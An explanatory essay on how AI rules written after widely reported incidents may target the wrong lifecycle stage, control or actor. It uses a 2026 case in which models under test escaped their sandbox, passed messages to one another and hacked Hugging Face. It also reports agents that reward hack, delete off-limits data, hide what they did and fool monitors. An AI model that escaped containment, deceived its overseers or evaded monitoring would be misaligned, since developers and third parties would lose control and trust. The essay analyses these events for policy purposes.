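# How incident-driven AI regulation can misplace where risk occurs

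## What incidents, controls and lifecycle stages are

Incident-driven regulation means writing or changing rules in response to a particular event, usually one that the press has covered widely. Much of the law on ships, aircraft and medicines developed this way. Artificial intelligence (AI) has now had such events too. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing internally got onto the internet, which OpenAI had not intended, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A rule written after such an event may remove a serious danger, or it may address only the place where something just went wrong while most of the danger lies elsewhere. Telling these cases apart requires a few terms that laws, databases and companies use in different senses.

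### Incidents and near misses

Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or does something its operators did not allow. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Many definitions of an incident are narrower, and they differ especially on near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and, for its own purposes, counted both harmful events and near misses as incidents.

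The AI Incident Database, a public archive of documents about harm from AI, covers both harm and near harm. Its editors' manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), counts an event as near harm only if the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system broke the chain. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard that stopped it is part of the system. Editors also presume that errors confined to testing fall outside the archive. The archive is therefore a better record of controls that failed than of controls that worked.

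In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses "incident" only for events that lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It classes events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as "hazards".

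Statutes tend to cover a smaller category. California's SB 53 requires the developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws). The term covers four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

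Three invented events show how much turns on the choice.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes a small firm's order records, and the firm loses a week's sales | Incident | Incident | Not reportable |
| An AI system orders ten times the right dose of a drug, and a nurse notices before giving it | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Not reportable |
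| In a coding test, a model feeds false logs to its developer's monitor, with no effect outside the company | Probably excluded | Hazard, if harm could plausibly follow | Reportable, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The incidents in the table all occur in the field if counted by the database's definition, and all in the laboratory if counted by the statute's. A legislator who asks where AI goes wrong will therefore get an answer that depends first on the definition used and then on the facts.

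Near misses can expose a weak control before anyone is harmed. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, holds that voluntary information-sharing generally suits near misses and other precursor events better than formal reporting does. Arnold and Llerena, however, would require companies to report the most serious kinds of events, such as the theft of a model, even when no harm has resulted. They also see voluntary reporting as flawed because a company that shares information draws more scrutiny than one that doesn't.

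### Controls, root causes and triggers

A control is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm. Many controls are technical. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They may also use monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, or run the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. Other controls are organisational, such as a rule on who may stop a training run.

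A root cause is a condition without which the incident would not have happened. An incident can have several, and some may be much older than the failure people saw. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University uses Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005, as an example. Attention settled on the broken levee, and a $14.5 billion flood control system followed. But hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths, and a stronger levee fixes neither. The levee was a root cause too, and rebuilding it was hardly a mistake, but the essay objects to addressing that cause alone.

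A trigger is an event that starts a legal duty, such as a model's release, a harm above some threshold, or a model reaching a certain level of capability. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new model on or before the day it makes the model available to others. Sharing the model with an outside body for evaluation does not count as making it available. The trigger sets the deadline for a company to act, and if the company never reaches the trigger, the duty does not apply.

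### One model from training to release

Take an imaginary model that a large developer starts training in January and sells from September.

In training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Outsiders see almost nothing of this stage. Part of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the process strengthens the behavior that scored well. Many of the tasks involve running code, so the model is already acting on real computers, usually from inside a sandbox. The developer's own infrastructure is the most exposed, followed by any outside system the model could reach if the sandbox failed to contain it. Training can also do harm when the sandbox works, as Perset and Aranda observe, if the developer infringes copyright in the material it uses. Besides sandboxes, the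 main safeguard is monitoring, and coverage varies. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was monitoring the reasoning of models in many, but not all, of its largest reinforcement learning runs before July 2026.

By May the developer is running internal tests of what the model can do. It often switches some safeguards off on purpose, because testers can't tell whether a model could attack a computer if it refuses to try. In the cybersecurity tests of July 2026, OpenAI ran its models without its reasoning monitors or the classifiers, review systems and standing instructions that protect its customers. That left the sandbox as the main remaining safeguard. OpenAI later built an evaluation to measure how much the missing layers mattered, and found that the software and instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product could cut a model's propensity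 to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The figure comes from one family of tests at one company, but it gives some idea of how much more dangerous the same model can be at one stage than at another. Testing exposes staff systems and any third party within the model's reach. Outside testers see what the developer invites them to see. OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival developer, have both let British and American government testers attack non-public versions of their classifiers.

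In June, employees begin to use the model for their own work. This stage is called internal deployment and may last weeks or months. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that these models often run with fewer restrictions and wider permissions than models on sale. Some are "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and some can change experimental code or launch training runs. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

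The company is exposed first here, but the public may be exposed later. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned or compromised model could poison its successor's training data or plant vulnerabilities in code. The damage would then reach the public through a later product. Governments cannot reliably tell which systems a company runs internally or what those systems can do. Outsiders do occasionally get access. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

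External deployment begins in September, when customers get access. Far more people are now exposed, both users and the people they target with the model. Safeguards are usually most extensive at this stage, and include refusal training, content filters, usage limits and logged access. The model's behavior is also most visible, because users complain, researchers test the model, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Releasing the weights is also external deployment, but anyone who downloads them can run the model outside the developer's filters and logs, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

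Real models do not follow such a calendar. Kwon and Casper argue that an internal system may move gradually from experiment to daily reliance without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. Stages also overlap, so Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by the task. Under their definition, a model that does sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data, counts even if the public can also use it. From September, our imaginary model may answer customers' questions and help train its successor on the same day.

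### Risk and the count of past incidents

Risk combines how likely an event is with how severe it would be. A simple measure for a whole technology adds up the products over all the events that might occur:

Risk = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

Here pᵢ is the number of times event i can be expected in a year (for a rare event, roughly its probability) and sᵢ is the harm each time. Suppose that small errors by AI agents happen 1,000 times a year and cost $1,000 each, which adds $1 million a year to the total. Suppose also that a catastrophic failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year and would cost $10 billion, which adds $10 million a year, ten times as much. After a decade the record will hold about 10,000 small errors and, with a probability of 99%, no catastrophe, so rules based only on the record would all target the small errors and miss the larger risk.

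Real records are less complete than this imaginary one. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a collection drawn from news reports and states that it probably contains only a subset of the events that occur.

Incident counts are the best guide to pᵢ for frequent events, and one surprising incident can justify a much higher estimate for every event of its kind. Counts are least useful for events that are too rare or too well hidden to have appeared yet. For those events, pᵢ is a matter of judgement, and people who disagree about it will also disagree about whether a rule is in the right place.

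### How a rule can miss

The central claim is that after a widely reported incident, lawmakers tend to place duties on the control that failed most visibly, while most of the risk they want to reduce may lie elsewhere. Either part could be true without the other. When both are true, the result is a misplaced rule, one whose duties fall on a stage, control or actor other than those that carry most of the risk the rule is meant to reduce. Whether a rule is misplaced depends on its own purpose, so a law against chatbot fraud is not misplaced merely because pandemics are worse than fraud. A law that applies to the right control but requires too little of it is weak rather than misplaced.

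A rule can cover the wrong lifecycle stage. If a public chatbot gave a user a working recipe for a toxin, lawmakers might respond by requiring a safety review before any model goes on sale. But the developer might also have a stronger model, with its refusals removed, that it has been using internally for three months. The rule wouldn't require a review of that model because it isn't for sale.

A rule can also target the right lifecycle stage but the wrong control. For example, a bank lets an AI agent make payments of any size without a person's approval, and the agent wires money to a fraudster after a filter misses a forged invoice. A new rule then sets a minimum accuracy for filters. But a cap on payments made without approval would have limited this loss, along with losses from tricks that no filter recognises.

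The third possibility is that a rule targets the wrong actor. A hospital buys an AI tool for drafting notes, then uses it to decide which patients doctors see first. A patient dies while waiting. Lawmakers order the model's developer to test for medical errors, although only the hospital knew of the new use and could have stopped it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticises current AI rules for relying on developers and model tests when harm often arises from how organisations use the models. Supporters of rules for developers reply that measures at training and release can reduce misuse across all later applications.

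An incident that leads lawmakers to a real gap in regulation would count against the claim, and the July 2026 breach may be one. Six months earlier, Kwon and Casper had argued on general grounds that regulation concentrated on released systems and left gaps around those used inside companies. The breach came from inside a company, and Arnold and Llerena concluded from it that transparency laws should shift their focus from release to non-public models. The match is imperfect, since the models were being tested and Kwon and Casper were writing about operational use, but both the breach and the earlier analysis point to risks from unreleased models.

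Rules broader than the incident that prompted them would also count against the claim. If one company's sandbox fails and lawmakers respond by requiring every developer to assess and manage risk at every stage, the narrow incident has not produced a narrow law. A fair test of the claim therefore has to include prominent incidents that led to good rules, because a list of known regulatory failures would automatically confirm it.

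## How a widely reported incident becomes a rule

An incident turns into a rule in roughly five steps. It attracts attention, people settle on a cause, someone proposes a remedy, a legislature or agency adopts it, and the rule stays in force after the attention has faded. Most of the research on these steps is about other subjects, such as toxic waste, floods and health policy, and is decades older than the AI incidents of 2026. People can make mistakes at every step, and an early mistake tends to end up in the rule.

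### Attention

People tend to think an event is more likely if they can easily recall an example of it. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this shortcut the availability heuristic and tested it in ten experiments. In one, they played recordings of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who compared the numbers, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the more famous names had more names on the list. In another, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter.

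People misjudge dangers in the same way. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked people to compare causes of death. According to a summary in Read the Sequences' *Availability*, the participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, but disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide was twice as common.

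Tversky and Kahneman thought the heuristic often gives the right answer, because frequent events are usually easier to recall. Their experiments tested it on things that can be counted, such as names and letters, and they only conjectured that it extends to unique events, such as an accidental nuclear war. Relying on memory can also make people underestimate a danger. They quote a 1962 study of flood plains by Robert Kates, who found that managers seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about. Before an incident, people may underrate a danger because nobody remembers a case of it. Afterwards, they may overrate that kind of event while still underrating dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

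*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how such a judgement can spread through a whole society. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt the belief that others seem to hold, and their agreement then persuades more people. In a reputational cascade, people endorse what they take to be the accepted view to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. The two often reinforce each other after a striking event, and the paper calls the combination an availability cascade. Activists, companies, officials and journalists may all try to start one, and the paper calls people who do so availability entrepreneurs, whether or not their motives are selfish.

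Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State that the Hooker Chemical Company filled with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste between 1942 and 1953. A neighbourhood later grew up around it. After the canal overflowed in 1976, tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged that they posed no threat. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door with a petition and later took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. In 1980 someone leaked a study that found chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page before the EPA's reviewers had checked it. Other scientists later discredited the study. By then, anyone who questioned the evidence risked being accused of helping to cover up a crime.

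Kuran and Sunstein picked Love Canal and two shorter cases because they thought the fear excessive, so their examples cannot show how often cascades mislead. They admit in a footnote that they are exploiting their readers' reliance on vivid examples. Their proposal to insulate civil servants more from public pressure is also disputed. Slovic, who had helped document the public's errors about causes of death, later criticized Sunstein's approach with Kahan and other colleagues in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). They wanted procedures that would keep risk regulation responsive to the public while making it rational and respectful of different cultural outlooks. The disagreement is partly about values. If people dread one kind of death more than another, spending more to prevent it isn't necessarily a mistake, and Kuran and Sunstein accept this as long as people have the facts roughly right.

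Attention does not always lead to a rule. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden calamity that draws the public and policymakers to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* examines the political outcomes of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters change political agendas and eventually policy. Whether a rule follows also depends on what people decide caused the event and which remedies are available.

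### Diagnosis and remedy

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a compelling story about an uncertain situation makes other stories harder to think of. They based this on earlier research into perception, not on their own ten experiments. If they are right, the first account of an incident could make it harder for lawmakers to think of other explanations, even though it appears when investigators know least and often comes from the organisation with the most to lose. That account also narrows the choice of remedy, because people will look for ways to stop machines if they conclude that a machine was too powerful, and for ways to supervise companies if they conclude that a company was careless.

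Many of those remedies exist before the incident. The political scientist John Kingdon reached this view in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of why some subjects rise on the American government's agenda while others do not. He drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, according to SuperSummary's guide to the book. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently: problems that people have noticed; proposals that specialists have been developing, sometimes for years; and politics, including elections and the public mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, and for a short time advocates can join a problem to a proposal while politicians are willing to act. Commons Library, an online resource for campaigners, advises them to have their "pet solutions" ready for that moment.

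DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say that Kingdon's framework is meant for ambiguous situations, in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. An incident with a disputed cause is one such situation. Kingdon drew his evidence from one national government in the 1970s, but Love Canal fits his description well. The EPA had begun drafting an ambitious law on contaminated sites before the story became national news in 1978, and Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to the law's passage in 1980.

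*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) collected several early reactions to the Hugging Face breach for *Fortune* the day after OpenAI disclosed its role. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that defenders needed open models without restrictions. An executive at a network security company wanted security controls outside the model. A founder who had worked on TSA PreCheck, the American scheme for screening air travellers, wanted better online credentials. Each saw the breach as a reason for something close to their existing work. They may still be right, since someone who has spent years on a problem may well have the best answer to it. But a breach with several causes can seem to support almost any of these proposals, and one may be adopted simply because it was ready.

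Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. A bill is hard to write in a day, so they had probably done much of the work before they knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

### Enactment and persistence

Whether a proposal becomes law depends heavily on what politicians need at the time. Governor Hugh Carey of New York was in a close race for re-election when he promised state aid to Love Canal in August 1978. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter was fighting Edward Kennedy for the Democratic nomination and needed Carey's support, which Carey used to obtain $15 million in federal money towards new homes for residents. Polls showed that 80% of Americans favoured prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. Congress then passed the Superfund law, which called for spending $1.6 billion over five years.

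Some contrary evidence was already available. A panel that Carey set up in early 1980 endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but Kuran and Sunstein say it had no appreciable influence on what followed. In 1982, after Superfund had become law, the EPA released its most thorough study, which was based on 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater and found no evidence of contamination in the area.

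Superfund also continued after the evidence stopped supporting it. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up waste sites, and in a 1987 study the EPA found that Americans ranked such sites first among environmental problems. Kuran and Sunstein attribute this partly to the silence of people who have come to doubt the accepted view. Speaking up would make a doubter unpopular and would change nothing unless others did the same, so most keep quiet, and younger people learn the accepted view from a debate with few objections. Kuran and Sunstein think cascades also help explain why the cost of American safety rules varies so much. Rules on steering columns and space heaters cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while some rules on carcinogens cost well over $10 million.

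Such persistence is an example of path dependence, in which an early choice makes later alternatives more expensive or harder to adopt. Agency orders can be easier to undo than statutes, which take another majority vote to repeal. Kahn and Forlini report that in June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models after Amazon found a way around one model's cyber safeguards. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help build a shared scale for grading such failures.

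### Three accounts of the Hugging Face breach

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026), a week after OpenAI's disclosure, that the process was already going wrong. She distinguished three accounts of the breach. In the first, the breach happened because OpenAI's models are so good, which is exciting. Delangue called the models' autonomy "quite mind-blowing", and people who shared his view hoped for more scientific cooperation between companies. In the second, the models are so good that they are dangerous. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against existential risk from AI, used the breach to renew calls for an international ban on superintelligence. In the third, OpenAI did its job badly. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with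 the safeties turned off."

Klonick favours the third account and thinks OpenAI encouraged the others. In her reading, the company's apology also read as promotion because it described models so capable and determined that they broke out. She does not accuse OpenAI of staging the breach, but she argues that warnings about a product's terrifying power help to advertise it, and that legislators who accept the description will regulate the wrong thing. A mandatory kill switch, which shuts a model down, is meant for a machine that is too powerful. In her view, it does nothing about a company that disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its sandbox and exposed an outside firm to harm, with no external oversight and no clear liability. She would require incident reports, independent audits of containment and testing, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to third parties.

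She adds two reasons for getting this right the first time. Export controls already let the government force a company to withdraw a model, so a kill switch law might add little. A poor rule is also hard to remove. Her example is that the privacy regime behind website cookie notices survives even though people know it is relatively ineffective.

The day before, Helen Toner, who directs a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, had published a different diagnosis in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026). She wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers still did not know how to prevent one. She noted that AI agents have a strong tendency to reward hack, reaching a goal or a high score in ways their developers did not intend. Agents have deleted data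 that was supposed to be off limits and concealed what they had done. If she is right, blocking one such method will not be enough, because a capable model may try another.

Yet Toner's remedies resemble Klonick's more than Miotti's. She sees the blind spot in how companies use unreleased models, and suggests running the tests that now precede a public release on each company's best internal model, perhaps every quarter. Later steps might include incident reporting and government examiners inside the companies, as in large banks. Both would therefore regulate what happens inside companies, although Klonick blames ordinary carelessness and Toner blames an unsolved scientific problem. A rule based on Klonick's account might require only an audit of security controls and logs, while one based on Toner's would also have to cover how the model tends to behave. But the breach happened during testing,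 so more frequent tests would also need the containment standards that Klonick wants.

### What OpenAI's August findings changed

OpenAI published its investigation on August 26, five weeks after the Kill Switch Act appeared. Much of it supports Klonick. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what this meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI also estimated that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, but it suggests OpenAI could have prevented this breach with tools of a kind it already used elsewhere.

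The findings fit less well with Klonick's claim that someone left the door open. OpenAI said that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown software flaws. It also traced the behaviour to training. During a run that contributed to the main model involved, the training process reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding systems, which became more common, and unauthorised messages between agents also increased. This is much closer to Toner's account, since better security would have contained the behaviour without removing it. Klonick could reply that the August account also came from OpenAI and also portrayed its models as formidable. However, OpenAI had the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike help validate its findings, and METR and Redwood Research investigated the alignment issues independently.

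Klonick's argument about the kill switch holds up fairly well. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, soon after an alert revealed unusual activity. During those eight days, the company's main problem was that it didn't know what was happening, and a shutdown button can't help people who don't know they need to press it. The ability to stop a model still matters, and a developer can't take it for granted, since by July 19 the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's new rules combine detection with shutdown. After the most severe kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and the company eventually wants these shutdowns to be automatic. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to build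 shutdown tools and also to report safety incidents, which is one of the items on Klonick's own list.

Despite this evidence, people still disagreed about the main cause. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* described the breach as a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued goals their developers did not intend, as much as a failure of security. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed warning signs. Both descriptions are accurate, but they could lead legislators to write different laws.

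### The case for an imperfect rule

Supporters of acting after an incident can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that governments might otherwise not act. Kahn and Forlini describe years in which researchers warned that AI systems might escape their developers' control and officials dismissed the idea as hypothetical or alarmist. Some experts came to believe that only a "Three Mile Island for AI", after the American nuclear accident of 1979, would put enough pressure on governments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told them that the breach might not produce regulation by itself, but that together with earlier alarming events, such as the release of Anthropic's Mythos, it made the trend clear. On this view, a legislator who waits for a full investigation may understand the problem better but no longer have the votes to pass a law.

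Kuran and Sunstein criticize Superfund but agree that campaigns built on striking events often do good by overcoming public apathy about long-neglected problems. In their model, a serious problem may also never reach the agenda, because anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish if the first reports of a danger are reassuring. Klonick's proposals, like the kill switch, depend on the attention that follows an incident, since Congress is more likely to consider audits of AI laboratories in the weeks after one of them has caused a breach.

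Whether an imperfect rule is better than none depends on how it affects the chances of passing a better one. Suppose a rule available now would remove 10% of a risk, and a better-aimed rule that doesn't yet have a majority would remove 40%. If adopting the first wouldn't change the chances of the second, legislators should adopt it as long as its benefits exceed its costs. If the first rule would prevent the second, waiting makes sense only when the better rule has more than a one-in-four chance of passing, because a quarter of 40% is 10%. The chance would have to be higher to make up for any harm in the meantime. Klonick's example of cookie notices suggests that a first rule can block a second. Defenders of the imperfect rule assume that the better one was unlikely to pass anyway.

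AI laws can pass without a disaster, as California's SB 53 did in 2025, well before the breach. But laws written in calmer times can also misjudge where risk occurs. According to Toner, none of the policies then in force for managing risks from frontier models would have required anyone to tell the public, or even a government body, about the breach, and it became known only because both companies chose to disclose it.

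## Why the record of known incidents is a poor map of risk

If OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept quiet about the July breach, it would have been just as dangerous, but anyone counting AI incidents would have counted one fewer. An incident enters the public record only when someone notices it and someone then makes it known, so for each lifecycle stage:

Known incidents = true incidents × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

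Harm at the same stage follows a different formula:

Harm = true incidents × average severity

The number of known incidents at a stage depends on how many occur, how likely they are to be detected and how likely they are to be disclosed, while the risk depends on how many occur and how severe they are. A legislator who uses known incidents to decide which stage needs a rule therefore assumes that detection, disclosure and severity are roughly equal at every stage, which is unlikely. Millions of people use a released chatbot, and any of them can post a screenshot of its mistakes. Usually only the developer sees what happens in an internal test, and it decides whether to tell anyone.

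### A worked example

Suppose released AI products cause 10,000 incidents in one year, with an average severity of 1. People notice 40% of these incidents and publicise half of those, so 20% become known. Internal testing causes only 20 incidents, but their average severity is 1,000. Developers detect all 20 and disclose 10% of them.

| | True incidents | Detected | Disclosed, if detected | Known incidents | Average severity | Harm |
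|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External use | 10,000 | 40% | 50% | 2,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Internal testing | 20 | 100% | 10% | 2 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Internal testing with more disclosure | 20 | 100% | 80% | 16 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

At first, external use accounts for 2,000 of the 2,002 known incidents but only a third of the harm. A legislator who relied on the incident count would ignore testing, which causes twice as much harm as external use.

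Developers then start disclosing 80% of their testing incidents. The known number rises eightfold, from 2 to 16, although the risk has not changed. If developers also halved the true number of testing incidents that year, the known number would still quadruple, to 8.

More openness alone would not correct the comparison. If every incident at both stages became known, the count would be 10,000 against 20, and external use would still look 500 times as bad. Most of the error in this example comes from ignoring severity, which is 1,000 times higher in testing. If the average severity of testing incidents were 100 instead, testing would cause 2,000 units of harm, and external use would be the larger problem, as the count suggests. People disagree about how severe laboratory incidents are or could become, and counting incidents cannot settle that disagreement.

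The true number of incidents is also hard to estimate from the known count. If two incidents are known, and the chance that an incident is both detected and disclosed is somewhere between 1% and 50%, the true number could be anywhere from about 4 to about 200.

### Open companies and their incident counts

Developers do not detect everything. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in which a researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, although monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October 2026, also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Because the attackers were experts looking for weaknesses, these exercises show that detection can fail but not how often it does.

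Disclosure varies even more. In June 2026, for example, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* held 44 cases in which AI agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR chose 18 that it found most interesting from its own evaluations, in which it had judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and 3 came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last 2 anonymously.

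METR compiled the catalogue for an assessment that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies' public documents supplied seven times as many incidents for Anthropic as for OpenAI, and none for Google or Meta. This is more likely to be because Anthropic published more than because the companies' agents behaved that differently. METR included only incidents that a public document described in sufficient detail, so a company that vaguely admitted to "some unexpected behaviour" would have added nothing to the total. Anthropic's models may also have misbehaved more often, or its staff may have used them more or watched them more closely, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the catalogue alone.

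If customers and legislators judge companies by counts of known incidents, a company can look better by disclosing less, or by monitoring less and so having less to disclose. Investigating an incident thoroughly can also bring more scrutiny. After OpenAI published its findings on the Hugging Face breach, Senator Josh Hawley launched an investigation and sent the company 16 questions, as midian182 of TechSpot reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. The questions may well have been justified, but a company that had not investigated would have had no findings to be questioned about.

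The catalogue also probably omits incidents in which an agent successfully erased the evidence. None of the 44 incidents it lists involved an agent that effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from the logs, and METR correctly concluded that routine monitoring could catch all 44 if companies applied it. But METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. In October 2026 it urged companies to treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security, because AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If models get better at this, detection will become less likely, especially for the most serious incidents.

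### Incidents that outsiders find

Public databases depend heavily on people outside the companies. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (May 2026) examined whether organisations had met their duties to monitor AI systems and report failures in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. They then used automated coding, based largely on keywords in the incident reports, to look for signs of compliance with nine provisions from the EU's AI Act, its data protection regulation and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. For example, they counted words about recalls or shutdowns as evidence that someone had withdrawn a system.

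Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 95%.

According to the study's section on limitations, the database probably underrepresents incidents that companies detect and resolve before anyone else hears of them, which may inflate the 95% share found by outsiders. If companies had quietly caught and fixed another 1,000 incidents, outsiders would have found 456 of 1,480, or 31%, and the database would look the same. The 95% is therefore weak evidence that companies almost never catch their own failures. It is even less useful for comparing the laboratory with the outside world, because the database generally excludes errors confined to testing.

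Mumtaz and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, against 5.3% of the others. They take this as a sign that internal monitoring is valuable, but caution that 24 cases are few and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. Part of the difference also comes from their coding, which used the way an incident came to light as one of the signs of monitoring. In addition, the study measures what the press mentioned, and a company may have monitored its system carefully without any journalist writing about it.

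The 95% figure is still informative about how incidents are disclosed. Most incidents in this sample became public through outsiders, who see very little of training, internal testing or internal deployment. Incidents at those stages therefore lack the main route into the record.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a record based on press coverage with a more complete one. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the collision reports with the AI Incident Database over 85 months. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the official count reached 22. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, although companies reported at least one collision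 every month.

The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant correlation. Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, ranging from no known incidents to a persistent, uncontrolled problem. The two records agreed in 15.3% of the months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

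Some of this mismatch is expected, since companies must report minor collisions that newspapers would not cover. But press coverage was also a poor guide to when collisions were becoming more common, and it did not provide the mileage. The true number of incidents depends on how much people use a technology as well as how often it fails, so the count can rise even as each car becomes safer. In the California data, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall, although the fall was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues warn that without context such as mileage, incident reports will probably persuade people that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

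### When nothing has happened yet

The record is least helpful when it is empty. Suppose an event has the same probability p in every trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians ask when that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This "rule of three" gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval and works well when n is greater than 30.

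A developer that has run 300 tests without a sandbox escape can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than one run in 100 would end in an escape. If it plans 10,000 runs next year, its clean record is compatible with as many as 100 escapes. The record is much too short for catastrophes that might happen once in a generation. After ten years without one, the 95% upper limit on the annual probability is still 26%.

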